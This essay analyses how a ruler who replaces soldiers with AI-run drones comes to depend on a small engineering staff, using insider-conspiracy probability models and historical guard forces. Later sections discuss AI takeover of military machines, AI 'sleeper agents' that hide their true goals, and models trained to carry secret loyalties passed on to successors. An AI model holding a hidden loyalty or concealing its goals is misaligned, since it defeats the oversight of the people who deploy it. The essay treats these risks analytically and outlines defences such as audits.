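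The US military has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. It operates thousands of combat aircraft, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People operate most of this equipment, which is generally physically guarded and not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was once responsible for about $400 million of it, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. The drones that armies now call AI-enabled mostly have human pilots, and need people to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

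He also doesn't expect this to change quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. He thinks each obstacle to a takeover could be overcome, but the worst outcomes are improbable because many unlikely things would have to happen together.

The arithmetic behind this is sound if the obstacles are independent. An attacker with an even chance of overcoming each of five obstacles gets past all of them about 3 per cent of the time. But one event can weaken several obstacles at once. For example, a government that rushes to automate in a war scare may cut both testing and human approval.

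Steckler's case is also weaker against an insider. A machine with no internet connection still occasionally needs new software, which maintainers supply. And a coup doesn't require control of two million troops, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

Software can also spread through an army faster than new weapons do. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, a US military AI service, has reached 1.5 million users. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used the AI model Claude, through the software company Palantir's Maven system, in the campaign against Iran. These cases suggest that an army may come to depend on shared software for information and advice long before it automates its weapons, though neither shows that anyone could take over an American tank by changing a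 program. The danger that a maintainer will distort what officers are told may therefore arise sooner than the danger that he will take command of their weapons.

Steckler is probably right that nobody could seize power in the United States today by taking over the military's machines. His evidence is less reassuring about a ruler who has already replaced his police with drones, because much of the argument depends on crews that this ruler has removed. Such a ruler might also replace people with machines faster than the Pentagon could. The American military has thousands of aircraft and tanks to replace and decades of habits to change, while a ruler who buys 1,000 drones to police one city can start from nothing.

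## The two risks compared in numbers

A staff of 300 has fewer possible traitors than an officer corps of 5,000, but a betrayal may need fewer of them. A simple probability model can weigh one fact against the other. Suppose a group has n members, each disloyal with probability p regardless of the others, and a betrayal needs k disloyal people. (Here p measures how common disloyalty is. In the earlier formula for one person's choice, it stood for the chance that a betrayal succeeds.)

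Everyone is loyal with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one defector is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of at least k defectors is the sum of the chances of exactly k, exactly k + 1 and so on up to n:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i people from n.

The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured p for an officer corps, let alone for a staff that doesn't exist yet. The figures below set p at one in a thousand for both groups, and twenty is a guess at how many officers plotters would need to mobilize a few battalions.

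| Group | Disloyal people needed | Chance that the group contains them |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 officers | 1 | 99.3% |
| 5,000 officers | 20 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 300 maintainers | 1 | 26% |
| 300 maintainers | 2 | 3.7% |
| 300 maintainers | 3 | 0.36% |

The officer corps almost certainly contains at least one traitor, and five on average, but it is extremely unlikely to contain twenty at once. The small staff is far more dangerous if one maintainer can betray the ruler alone. Each additional person who must approve a change cuts the risk roughly tenfold, but the staff becomes safer than the officers only when a betrayal requires seven maintainers. Few organisations would ask seven engineers to sign off every update.

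These are chances that enough traitors exist, which is higher than the chance that they act.

### Fewer people or more approvers

When both groups have the same threshold, the smaller one is always safer. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards to nuclear sites could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains one reason using aircraft engines. Extra engines make it more likely that at least one keeps running, but also that one catches fire and brings the aircraft down. A maintainer who can act alone poses a similar risk, so a ruler has good reason to want few such maintainers.

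But the risk falls slowly as the staff shrinks. With a threshold of one, the ruler would have to cut the staff from 300 to about 38 to reduce the risk as much as adding a second approver would, and to ten to bring it down to 1 per cent. He might then have too few people left to check one another. Bunn (2004) writes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule.

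Vetting alone isn't much better. To bring the risk down to 1 per cent with a threshold of one, it would have to lower p about thirtyfold, to one in 30,000. A test that catches 80 per cent of traitors lowers p only about fivefold, which leaves a risk of 6 per cent even if the ruler dismisses everyone who fails. With a threshold of two, halving p is enough to reach 1 per cent, because it cuts the risk to about a quarter. Vetting and a second approver therefore work much better together than either does alone.

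A ruler with five separate drone systems is in danger only if at least three of the five staffs contain a traitor, and the chance of that is 4.5 per cent. Adding a second approver to the single shared system brings the risk to 3.7 per cent for much less money. But the separate systems still work if the approver signs without reading.

### If disloyalty is more common

The reassuring figure for officers depends heavily on p.

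| Share of people who are disloyal | 20 of 5,000 officers | 1 of 300 maintainers | 2 of 300 maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00003% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% | 12% |
| 4 in 1,000 | 53% | 70% | 34% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 87% | 78% | 44% |

When p rises fivefold, the officers go from almost perfectly safe to more dangerous than maintainers who can each act alone. The ranking reverses when p is slightly under one in 200. With two approvers, it reverses at a lower p, between two and four in 1,000. A ruler whom many of his officers want gone may therefore reduce his risk by switching to machines, although a 78 per cent chance of having a traitor with full access is still a high risk.

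Real officer corps probably don't resemble the top row. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a worldwide record kept at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026. Even if there had been 200 countries throughout, that would be about one coup or attempt per country every 18 years. At 3 in 10 million a year, there should have been none. If every plot needed twenty officers out of 5,000, a p of 0.0027 would produce roughly the observed rate. Some plots needed fewer, and armies vary greatly in size, so 0.0027 is not an estimate of how many officers are disloyal, but the comparison does show that the figure of 3 in 10 million deserves little trust.

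The two groups may also differ in p. If foreign intelligence services concentrate on the maintainers and raise their p to one in 100, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one maintainer is a traitor. A small staff could instead have a lower p, because the ruler can afford to spend more on choosing and paying each member. Bunn cites reports that some American nuclear plants, hiring guards in a hurry after the September 2001 attacks, checked their backgrounds less thoroughly.

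### If people turn disloyal together

Another explanation for the number of coups is that officers don't become disloyal independently of one another. A lost war or a massacre gives many of them the same grievance at once. In Singh's account of coups as coordination, each officer also becomes more willing to join when he expects others to.

Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance of a crisis that raises p from one in 1,000 to one in 100 for everybody.

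| Disloyal people needed | No crisis possible | One-in-twenty chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 officers | 0.00003% | 5% |
| 1 maintainer | 26% | 29% |
| 2 maintainers | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| 3 maintainers | 0.36% | 3.2% |

The possibility of a crisis hardly changes the danger from a lone maintainer, because the staff was already likely to include a disloyal one. It multiplies the danger from the officers by more than 100,000, because in a crisis the corps contains about fifty disloyal officers and twenty are easy to find. When a crisis is possible, the small staff becomes safer than the corps at a threshold of three instead of seven. But each added approver also protects the ruler less than before. The second approver cuts the risk by a factor of four and the third by little more than two, since whatever turns the programmer against the ruler may turn the reviewers too.

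People who design security systems tend to overlook conspiracies among insiders. Bunn and Sagan report a survey of nuclear security experts in which nobody rated such a conspiracy as a highly credible threat. Yet conspiracies of this kind made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database, and in 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons plant tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The two guards who killed Indira Gandhi also conspired, over a shared grievance.

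Evidence from ordinary crime supports the same conclusion. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that one person acted alone in 51 per cent of cases, two acted together in 18 per cent, and three or more in 31 per cent. If each extra conspirator made a crime ten times rarer, groups of three or more would be rare. The figures overstate the danger to a ruler, because fewer than half of the accomplices were fellow employees and the rest were mostly suppliers or customers. They also cover only detected frauds.

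A thief often recruits an accomplice because he can't get round a control alone. The median loss was $55,000 for one person and $324,000 for three or more, and ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get round controls together. A disloyal maintainer who needs a second signature has the same reason to recruit a colleague, who may have been loyal until then. If a lone traitor had a one-in-ten chance of persuading or bribing a colleague to help, the risk under a two-person rule would rise from 3.7 per cent to about 5.9 per cent.

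### Finding a partner

So far, every set of traitors large enough to act has counted as a danger, even if its members have never met. In practice, they have to find one another and agree to take the risk, and both are easier in a small group.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". People share the benefit of a joint effort whether or not they contribute, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), Esteban and Ray give two reasons why this temptation grows with group size: each person's contribution matters less, and each share is smaller if the group has to divide the prize.

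Both reasons apply to a betrayal. An officer who wants the ruler gone can stay at home and hope that twenty others will act. If two maintainers must both sign, neither can do that, because nothing will happen without him. And if a foreign government offers $100 million to be split evenly, two maintainers get $50 million each, while twenty officers get $5 million each.

Esteban and Ray show that Olson's rule doesn't always hold. In their model of competing groups, the result depends on how quickly the burden of effort grows as a person does more. If it grows at least as fast as the square of the effort, larger groups are more likely to win, even when their members must divide the whole prize among themselves. A coup involves a lot of work to share, since no single officer can win over every barracks without attracting attention, whereas changing control software may take one person an afternoon.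 Olson's rule therefore probably fits maintainers better than officers, though he was writing about interest groups, whose members rarely risk execution as plotters do.

Plotters who are willing to act must also be able to find one another. Suppose a traitor on the staff of 300 needs one partner, and exactly one of his 299 colleagues would say yes. He approaches them one at a time, and each loyal colleague has an even chance of reporting him. If he chooses at random, he has a 0.7 per cent chance of finding his partner before anyone reports him. If years of working together have let him narrow the candidates to five, including the right one, his chance is 39 per cent.

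How well colleagues know one another therefore matters more than how many of them are disloyal. Engineers on a staff of 300 have to meet for work anyway, so they may know most of the others and have plenty of chances to test a colleague with a joke about the ruler. An officer can know his own regiment that well, but not 5,000 people.

### Leaks and informers

Every partner is also somebody who may talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for the chance that a conspiracy of N people leaks within t years:

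L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − r)^N])

Here r is the chance that one conspirator gives the secret away in a year. When r is small, the exponent is close to −trN, so doubling the number of plotters raises the risk of exposure about as much as doubling the time they have to wait.

Grimes estimated r from three scandals: the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study that left black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. The lowest estimate was about 4 in a million, and the highest, from the FBI case, was about 60 times greater. Using the lowest, he calculated that at most 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

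Critics have faulted both the mathematics and the data. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, noticed that in some of Grimes's graphs the chance that a conspiracy has already leaked falls as its members die, which is impossible. The economist Richard Tol pointed out in PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016) that a suitable method had existed since 1972. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses a formula that adds up the risk over time. The error makes no difference when the number of plotters stays constant, as it does here.

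Grimes's data are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only exposed conspiracies, which may make leaks look too likely. Grimes also counted whole agencies as conspirators, including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, which makes each person look far too discreet. If only 300 of them had known about the programme, r would be about 100 times higher. Hagen adds, following the philosopher M Dentith, that none of the three whistleblowers had been a conspirator. Robbins notes that the data include no conspiracies of ten or twenty people, the size that matters to a ruler.

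At Grimes's lowest rate, all 300 maintainers could conspire for ten years with only a 1.2 per cent chance of a leak, which is absurd for a palace plot. The Cline Center's coup record points to a much higher rate. Besides coups and attempts, it lists 281 conspiracies, or 24 per cent of all its cases. Rulers may have invented some of these as an excuse for a purge, and the list omits plots that nobody discovered. But if the typical plot involved twenty people for six months, that share implies an r of about 4 per cent, nearly 10,000 times Grimes's figure. At that rate, two maintainers plotting for six months would have only a 4 per cent chance of exposure.

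Two maintainers may not need to keep a plot secret for six months. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies succeed if they stay secret just long enough. A coup plotter has to keep his secret while he recruits, but two maintainers who already trust each other may have to keep theirs only for the days until the next update.

A ruler can shift these odds by paying people to inform. *TEE-BFT* (2025), a paper on data-centre security, models the detection of a group of m insiders. If defenders detect each insider with probability q, they detect the group with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. The organiser already risks detection while recruiting. If one person in ten is an informer, an organiser who needs one partner has a 10 per cent chance of approaching an informer, and one who needs nineteen has an 86 per cent chance.

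Informers therefore reduce the risk from the officers more than the risk from the small staff. In the example with a possible crisis, they cut the risk posed by twenty officers from 5 per cent to 0.7, but the risk posed by two maintainers only from 7.5 to 6.8. The small staff would then be safer only if a betrayal needed five of its members, instead of three without informers. A ruler with a good network of informers in his army has more to lose by replacing that army than one whose officers already trust each other more than they fear him.

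## What makes a technician hard to replace

Informers may tell a ruler which of his maintainers is disloyal, but he can act on this only if someone else can do that person's job. A technician is indispensable when three conditions hold: the force stops working without him, few other people can do what he does, and training a successor takes longer than the ruler can wait. All three are necessary. A garrison's cook is not indispensable, because the garrison can find another the same day. Nor is the last expert on an obsolete drone, because the force no longer needs his skill. The only engineer who understands how the machines authenticate orders could well meet all three conditions.

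How long a ruler would have to go without a technician's work limits what the technician can ask for. Suppose the ruler's drones will run for 20 days without him, a successor needs 90 days to learn the job, and each day without drones costs the ruler $2 million. Losing the technician would leave the ruler without drones for 70 days, so he should be willing to pay up to $140 million to keep him. If a successor could be ready in 30 days, the limit would fall to $20 million, and if one could be ready in 20 days, it would fall to zero. The technician would probably get much less than the limit, since the ruler has other ways to respond to a demand for money and may expect another demand next year.

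### Machines that only a few men could repair

The French sociologist Michel Crozier found this kind of power in the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly. Rules governed almost everything there. Seniority decided who did which job, and workers rarely moved from one grade to another. But breakdowns were unpredictable, and only the maintenance workers, about a dozen highly skilled men in each workshop, could repair the machines. The production workers had to stay on good terms with these men, even though they were not their bosses. The supervisors, nominally in charge of the shop floor, had so little influence that most took no pride in any part of their work.

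Crozier draws a general rule from cases like this in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Where nearly everything is predictable, people who control one of the few remaining uncertainties gain power over everyone it affects, and they gain more when fewer uncertainties remain. He writes that "the more narrowly the organization is regulated, the greater the independence of the experts". The experts keep this power only as long as nobody can reduce their own work to rules.

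A dictator is likely to make himself more dependent on his engineers without meaning to. Crozier describes organisations that respond to every failure by adding rules and moving decisions to the top, where people know least about the problem. A ruler who did this would gain control over his clerks and repair crews, whose work is easy to prescribe, but the engineers who deal with unforeseen faults would become more important. Crozier adds that rigid organisations change mainly through crises, in which people come to depend on "some strategic individual's arbitrary whim". If a ruler's drones fail during an uprising, that individual may be an engineer who maintains them.

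Crozier's evidence comes from French public administration, and he warns that his model reflects this. The maintenance workers also had an employer who was bound by the same rules as they were and, unlike a dictator, could not simply punish them for being difficult.

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) traces a department's power to the division of labour instead of the personal authority of its head. According to the theory, a department becomes powerful if it can cope with uncertainty, if no other department can take over its work, and if many other activities depend on it. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), Hickson recalled that he and four colleagues at the University of Alberta chose what to study because of a footnote in an American textbook, which mentioned Crozier's idea before Crozier's own book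 came out.

The last two of these closely match the conditions that make a technician indispensable. Coping with uncertainty helps explain why a successor takes so long to train. Nobody can write complete instructions for a fault that has never happened, so a new engineer needs experience as well as a manual of past faults.

The team tested the theory on small breweries and packaging factories, which it chose because their departments were easy to compare, and Hickson says the results were clear. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, later questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argues that the theory is still open to the kinds of criticism made of earlier models, which a previous critic had faulted for neglecting power altogether.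 The main gap in applying the theory to rulers is that they can imprison their engineers, while brewery managers can't.

### Three governments and the experts they needed

In 2022, Russia tried to retain technology workers as a group by offering them draft deferments, cheap mortgages and tax exemptions. When Putin ordered mobilisation seven months after the invasion, the government exempted IT workers from that too. Gunitsky admits that this may look excessive, since an AI system needs only a few engineers, but he argues that a regime has to keep the whole pool because it can't know in advance which engineers it will need and can't train replacements quickly.

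This is persuasive, but it overstates how much dependence would hurt a ruler who already had his staff. Russia was also trying to keep banks, telephone companies and government offices running, so losing thousands of programmers could hurt even if no single one was indispensable. Many workers left the country, which they could do without organising or making a demand.

In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, demanding higher pay and a shorter week. Federal law forbade them to strike, but their union believed the government could not keep aircraft flying without them. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000 of them.

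The union was right that controllers were essential and that new ones took years to train, but it underestimated how long the government could wait. Officials had prepared for a strike, and they ran the system with supervisors, controllers who had stayed at work, and others borrowed from the armed forces. They also told airlines to fly less, so they needed fewer controllers. Most flights were soon running again, though the agency took years to rebuild its workforce.

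In the late 1930s Stalin's secret police arrested many leading Soviet engineers, mostly on invented charges, and put some of them to work in prison design bureaus. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev led a team of prisoners in Moscow that designed the Tu-2 bomber. Vladimir Petlyakov, another prisoner, designed the aircraft that became the Pe-2, one of the main Soviet bombers of the Second World War. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, joined Tupolev's team after being held in a labour camp in the Far East. The government could free designers whose work succeeded and send those who failed back to a camp.

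So a state can coerce scarce experts into doing excellent work. But control software is harder to check than an aircraft. A test pilot can find out whether a bomber flies fast enough, and officials can wait months for a better design. The prisoners who designed the bombers also could not control them once the air force had them. A software maintainer, by contrast, often works in a hurry on machines that are already guarding the palace, and a change that passes every test may still give somebody else access.

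Prison also changes the prisoner's motives. In the earlier formula, an engineer betrays the ruler if his expected gain exceeds W + K, the value of his position plus his loyalty. A prisoner's position is worth very little to him, and his loyalty may be negative, since he might accept a loss to see the ruler fall. Coercion therefore makes an engineer less likely to refuse work but more willing to sabotage it. A ruler could have prisoners write code and free engineers check and release it, but then he needs free engineers who understand the code as well as the prisoners do.

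| Group | Could the employer wait or find others? | Could they leave? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| French maintenance workers | Not while a machine stood idle | They had no need to | Power over the shop floor |
| Russian IT workers, 2022 | Not quickly | Yes | Exemptions and subsidies |
| US air traffic controllers, 1981 | Yes, by using substitutes and cutting flights | Yes, by giving up the profession | Dismissal |
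| Soviet engineers in prison bureaus | Yes, design work took months anyway | No | Forced labour, with release as a reward |

All four groups were highly skilled, so skill doesn't explain the differences. The American government won mainly because it had prepared for a strike and could accept worse service for a while. Similarly, a ruler who owns 1,000 drones and needs only 600 to police the city can ground the broken ones if his hardware repair crews walk out. But he has no working drones to fall back on if the system that authenticates orders fails on all of them at once.

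Russia's experience probably resembles the ordinary problem of keeping engineers, while the prison bureaus resemble what a frightened ruler might do after closing the border. A closed border would stop the engineers from leaving but would not help him tell whether they were working honestly.

### Making the next departure harmless

The simplest remedy is for the engineer to record how the system works and how he repaired it last time, so that his successor needs less training. But the engineer gives up his bargaining power by doing so. Crozier's maintenance workers ignored the blueprints and maintenance directions, which had disappeared from the factories, and relied on individual machine settings that only they knew. They could prefer this without disliking their employer. AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon* quotes Crozier as saying that a worker can also think, and so is "free to play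 his own game".

The ruler can't judge documentation by reading it, but he can test it by sending its author on holiday for a month and telling the other engineers to release an update without telephoning him. If they fail, the ruler has found a gap while the author is still alive and on good terms with him. The ruler loses a month of one engineer's work, and the update may be late. Good documentation is also a security risk, because anyone who steals it learns how to attack the machines.

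Documents help only if someone is competent to use them. The ruler could hire a second or third person for every essential job. Suppose there are 100 such jobs, and each person has a one-in-ten chance of leaving, dying or refusing to work in a given year. Suppose also that one person in a thousand is disloyal and that each person costs $500,000 a year.

| People able to do each job | Jobs with nobody left after a year, on average | Chance that the staff includes a traitor | Annual cost |
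|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.5% | $50 million |
| 2 | 1 | 18% | $100 million |
| 3 | 0.1 | 26% | $150 million |

A second technician is clearly worth having, since he removes nine gaps out of ten. A third costs as much as the second but removes less than one more of the ten. Each addition also makes the staff more likely to include a traitor, so reducing dependence on any one technician seems to increase the risk of betrayal.

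Hiring a second expert for each job need not increase the risk of betrayal, because the second expert can check the first. With only one expert for each job, a rule that two people must approve every change is hard to apply honestly, since the second signature comes from somebody who doesn't understand the change. With two experts for each job, the rule can work, and the chance that the staff contains the two traitors needed to defeat it is about 1.7 per cent, compared with a 9.5 per cent risk from 100 people whom nobody can check. The ruler's extra $50 million therefore buys protection against betrayal as well as resignation. The calculation assumes that people leave independently, so the second experts offer no protection if the whole staff stops work together.

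The understudy has to do real work on the system, because one who only reads reports will forget what he knew and will not notice when the system changes. A ruler who is short of money or qualified engineers may be tempted to give the understudy other duties, and would then not discover that the understudy's knowledge was out of date until he needed him to take over.

Rotation is a cheaper way to get some of the same protection. It spreads knowledge through the staff if engineers return to their old posts from time to time, but loses knowledge if they move for good. If each of the 100 engineers spent one day in five learning a colleague's job, the ruler would lose a fifth of their time, worth about $10 million a year, instead of paying $50 million for another hundred people.

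If engineers rotated between jobs, a colleague could cover for one who left, but he would have to do two jobs until a successor arrived. Rotation also gives each engineer access to more of the system. Someone who has written, tested and released code knows how each group might miss a harmful change. The ruler can remove old access whenever an engineer moves, but a CIA developer kept a secret way in after his managers tried to remove his.

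Hiring technicians abroad gives the ruler more candidates, and he can replace one foreigner with another more easily than he can train a citizen from scratch. But he may lose them all at once if their government calls them home, and a ruler who rents a whole AI system can lose access to it too.

Foreign staff can do the work now while local understudies learn it over several years. But the foreigners have little reason to teach them well, because doing so would make the foreigners easier to replace, just as blueprints would have made the tobacco factories' maintenance workers easier to replace. A ruler could pay the foreigners a bonus when a local engineer passes the holiday test.

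### Handing maintenance to AI

An AI system that maintained the machines would not emigrate or strike. Companies already use AI to write much of their code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and later 75 per cent, with human developers reviewing it. AI agents and developers working together also finished one complex code migration six times faster than had been possible a year earlier.

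Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its AI models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that humans remained involved even as AI took over some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

Other evidence from the same autumn points to faster change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)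 describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but still perform unevenly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps people build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

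These reports conflict less than they seem to, because AI can speed up the work a good deal while a person still takes part in most of it. The 88 per cent is also a share of changes, not hours. In the earlier example of 75,000 changes a year, 66,000 would involve a human. If AI did enough of the work that the human spent only five minutes on each, those changes would take 5,500 hours of human work a year, or about three people working full time.

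Three technicians would be much easier to pay and guard than 300. By Crozier's reasoning, they would also be in an unusually strong position, because the machines would handle everything predictable and the technicians would deal with whatever the AI could not. A ruler could keep spare technicians, but they would have little to do and would find it hard to stay competent.

Automation makes a technician harder to replace if, after supervising the AI for five years, he is the only person who understands the system. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, writes that AI moved her team's bottleneck from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes reviewers struggling with huge changes that no one understands because no person wrote them. Employees who share memes about bad tools are not a random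 sample, but the difficulty is easy to believe.

AI could also make technicians easier to replace. A system that can write control software can usually explain it, so a new engineer could ask it why a setting exists and what would happen if he changed it. In the earlier example, the most a technician could demand fell from $140 million to $20 million when training time was cut from 90 days to 30, and a good AI tutor might shorten training that much. It would help most where the knowledge is in the code or the records, but it could not pass on what an engineer had deliberately kept out of both.

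A sensible ruler would probably use AI to make his human staff easier to replace before he tried to do without them. He would still have to trust the AI's explanations as well as its code.

### Whoever trained the AI

An AI system that maintains the machines has the same access as the engineers it replaces. It can change what every drone accepts as an order, and the ruler can't evaluate its work any better than he could evaluate theirs. He now has to ask whether the AI and the people who trained it are loyal.

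Forethought thinks that the leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk of creating AI with secret loyalties, especially once they have replaced their employees with obedient AI. A chief executive could order that AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until one of them ran an army's weapons, and no human employee would have to know about it.

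Nobody has yet caught a military system with a secret loyalty, but researchers have built AI "sleeper agents", which hide their true goals until they have a chance to act on them. Forethought thinks a secret loyalty would be especially hard to detect if the AI's makers were technically far ahead of its inspectors, as they would be if a dictator rented AI that his country couldn't build.

The usual ways to influence an engineer have no obvious counterpart for an AI system. A foreign agent can't threaten its relatives, and it won't turn against the ruler over a missed promotion. But the ruler can't raise its pay or frighten it either. If the people who trained it gave it a secret loyalty, he is unlikely to win it over afterwards.

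A second approver cut the risk from 300 human maintainers to 3.7 per cent, but that calculation does not apply to 300 copies of one AI model, because either all of them have a secret loyalty or none does. If the chance that the model has one is 1 per cent, the ruler's risk is 1 per cent whether one copy approves each change or fifty do.

He would be safer with such a model than with the human staff if the figure of 1 per cent were right, but in more danger if the true figure were above 3.7 per cent, and he has no way to measure it. Two models from unrelated suppliers, each checking the other's changes, would reduce a 1 per cent risk to 0.01 per cent if their loyalties were independent. Their loyalties would not be independent if one supplier had trained its model on the other's output, or if the same intelligence service had infiltrated both companies.

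Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and its training code. It also recommends security strong enough to stop even a company's own senior executives from tampering, and AI systems that refuse to help insert a secret loyalty. The company has to do most of this, so a ruler who buys a finished model must take the company's word or send his own experts to check. Those experts would need to understand how to train advanced AI, which is a rarer skill than maintaining drones. If only five people in his country can do this, he has to keep all five, and he can't check their report.

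## Whether technicians could become a praetorian class

A praetorian class is a group that a ruler hires for protection and that uses its position to extract favours or choose who rules. The name comes from the Praetorian Guard, the household troops of the Roman emperors. An expert whom a ruler has to keep can ask for money, but choosing the next ruler is a far bigger demand, and even armed guards have rarely kept that power for long.

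### How the Roman guard came to make emperors

Augustus, the first emperor, seems to have seen the danger. He kept only three of the guard's nine cohorts in Rome, lodged the others in nearby towns, and later divided the command between two prefects. In about AD 23, under his successor Tiberius, the prefect Sejanus gathered all the cohorts in one fortified camp on the edge of the city. Several thousand well-paid soldiers could now talk to one another every day, and the nearest legions were weeks away on the frontiers.

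In AD 41, officers of the Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Caligula. While the Senate discussed restoring the republic, guardsmen found his uncle Claudius in the palace, took him to their camp and proclaimed him emperor. Claudius promised them 15,000 sesterces each, about five years' pay, and the Senate gave way. The guardsmen also had reason to oppose a republic, since it would have had no emperor for them to guard.

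The Praetorian Guard helped bring down Nero in 68 by deserting him. Governors in Gaul and Spain had rebelled. The prefect Nymphidius Sabinus persuaded the guardsmen that Nero had effectively fled, and promised each of them 30,000 sesterces to declare for Galba, the governor in Spain. Nero woke one night to find his guards gone, and killed himself after the Senate declared him a public enemy. Galba then refused to pay. The guardsmen murdered him in January 69 and made Otho emperor, but an army from the Rhine defeated Otho three months later. The winner, Vitellius, discharged the guardsmen and replaced them with his own men.

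In 193 the guard murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to restore discipline, and offered the throne for sale. Cassius Dio, then a senator in Rome, describes two men bidding against each other at the camp. Didius Julianus won by offering each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. He reigned for nine weeks, until Septimius Severus arrived with the army of the Danube. Severus ordered the guardsmen to parade without weapons, surrounded them with his legionaries, dismissed them and banished them from the city. He then built a larger guard from his own soldiers, but in 217 its prefect, Macrinus, had Severus's son Caracalla murdered and took the throne.

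The guard sold the empire only once, although Gunitsky describes it as auctioning the empire by the second century. The buyer did badly, and of the three emperors whom the guard put on the throne in these episodes, only Claudius lasted, because the frontier armies accepted him. Vitellius and Severus also replaced the guardsmen easily. The guardsmen were powerful because they were the largest armed force near the palace, and they lost that power whenever a larger force arrived.

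### Guards with nobody else to turn to

Some rulers tried to avoid the problem by recruiting guards who had no families or allies in the country. Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan of Egypt in the 1240s, bought enslaved boys, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and had them converted to Islam and trained as cavalry. These soldiers, called Mamluks, owed their position to him. He died in 1249, while a crusading army was in Egypt. His son Turanshah began giving the best posts to his own followers, and in 1250 the Mamluks killed him. They and their successors ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

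The boys had depended on al-Salih personally, and when he died they were a trained army loyal mainly to one another. A ruler who sends poor boys abroad to study engineering may win their gratitude, but his heir can't count on it.

Many of the Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' infantry, were originally taken as boys from Christian families in the Balkans and made the sultan's slaves. They never took the throne, but they came to have something close to a veto over military reform. In 1622 they overthrew Osman II, who was said to be planning a new army to replace them, and he was killed soon afterwards. In 1807 they helped to depose Selim III, who had already built a new army on European lines. Mahmud II prepared for years, winning over senior officers and strengthening his artillery. In 1826 he provoked the Janissaries into a revolt, shelled their barracks and abolished the corps.

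The Janissaries fought hardest against their own replacement. An engineering staff would have the same reason to oppose a second supplier or a training scheme for successors, and its opposition could be much quieter.

### The argument for digital praetorians

The idea that engineers might gain the praetorian guard's power over a ruler predates *The AI Autocrat*. An anonymous commenter on Kling's blog post *1984 finally has arrived* wrote that autocrats had once been vulnerable to a military faction and might in future "be taken down by a project manager".

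Gunitsky and Schneier start with what a ruler hopes to gain from AI, which he can use to watch unreliable subordinates or to replace them. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, interrupted the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. Two years later Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were artificial. Artificial presenters need no salary and will not protest on air.

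The ruler comes to depend on engineers whose work he can't judge. According to the article, those who run his surveillance decide which information is important enough to pass on and how to present it. They also determine which threats the system flags, and they can adjust the software that selects whose posts to suppress and whom to arrest without anyone in the palace noticing.

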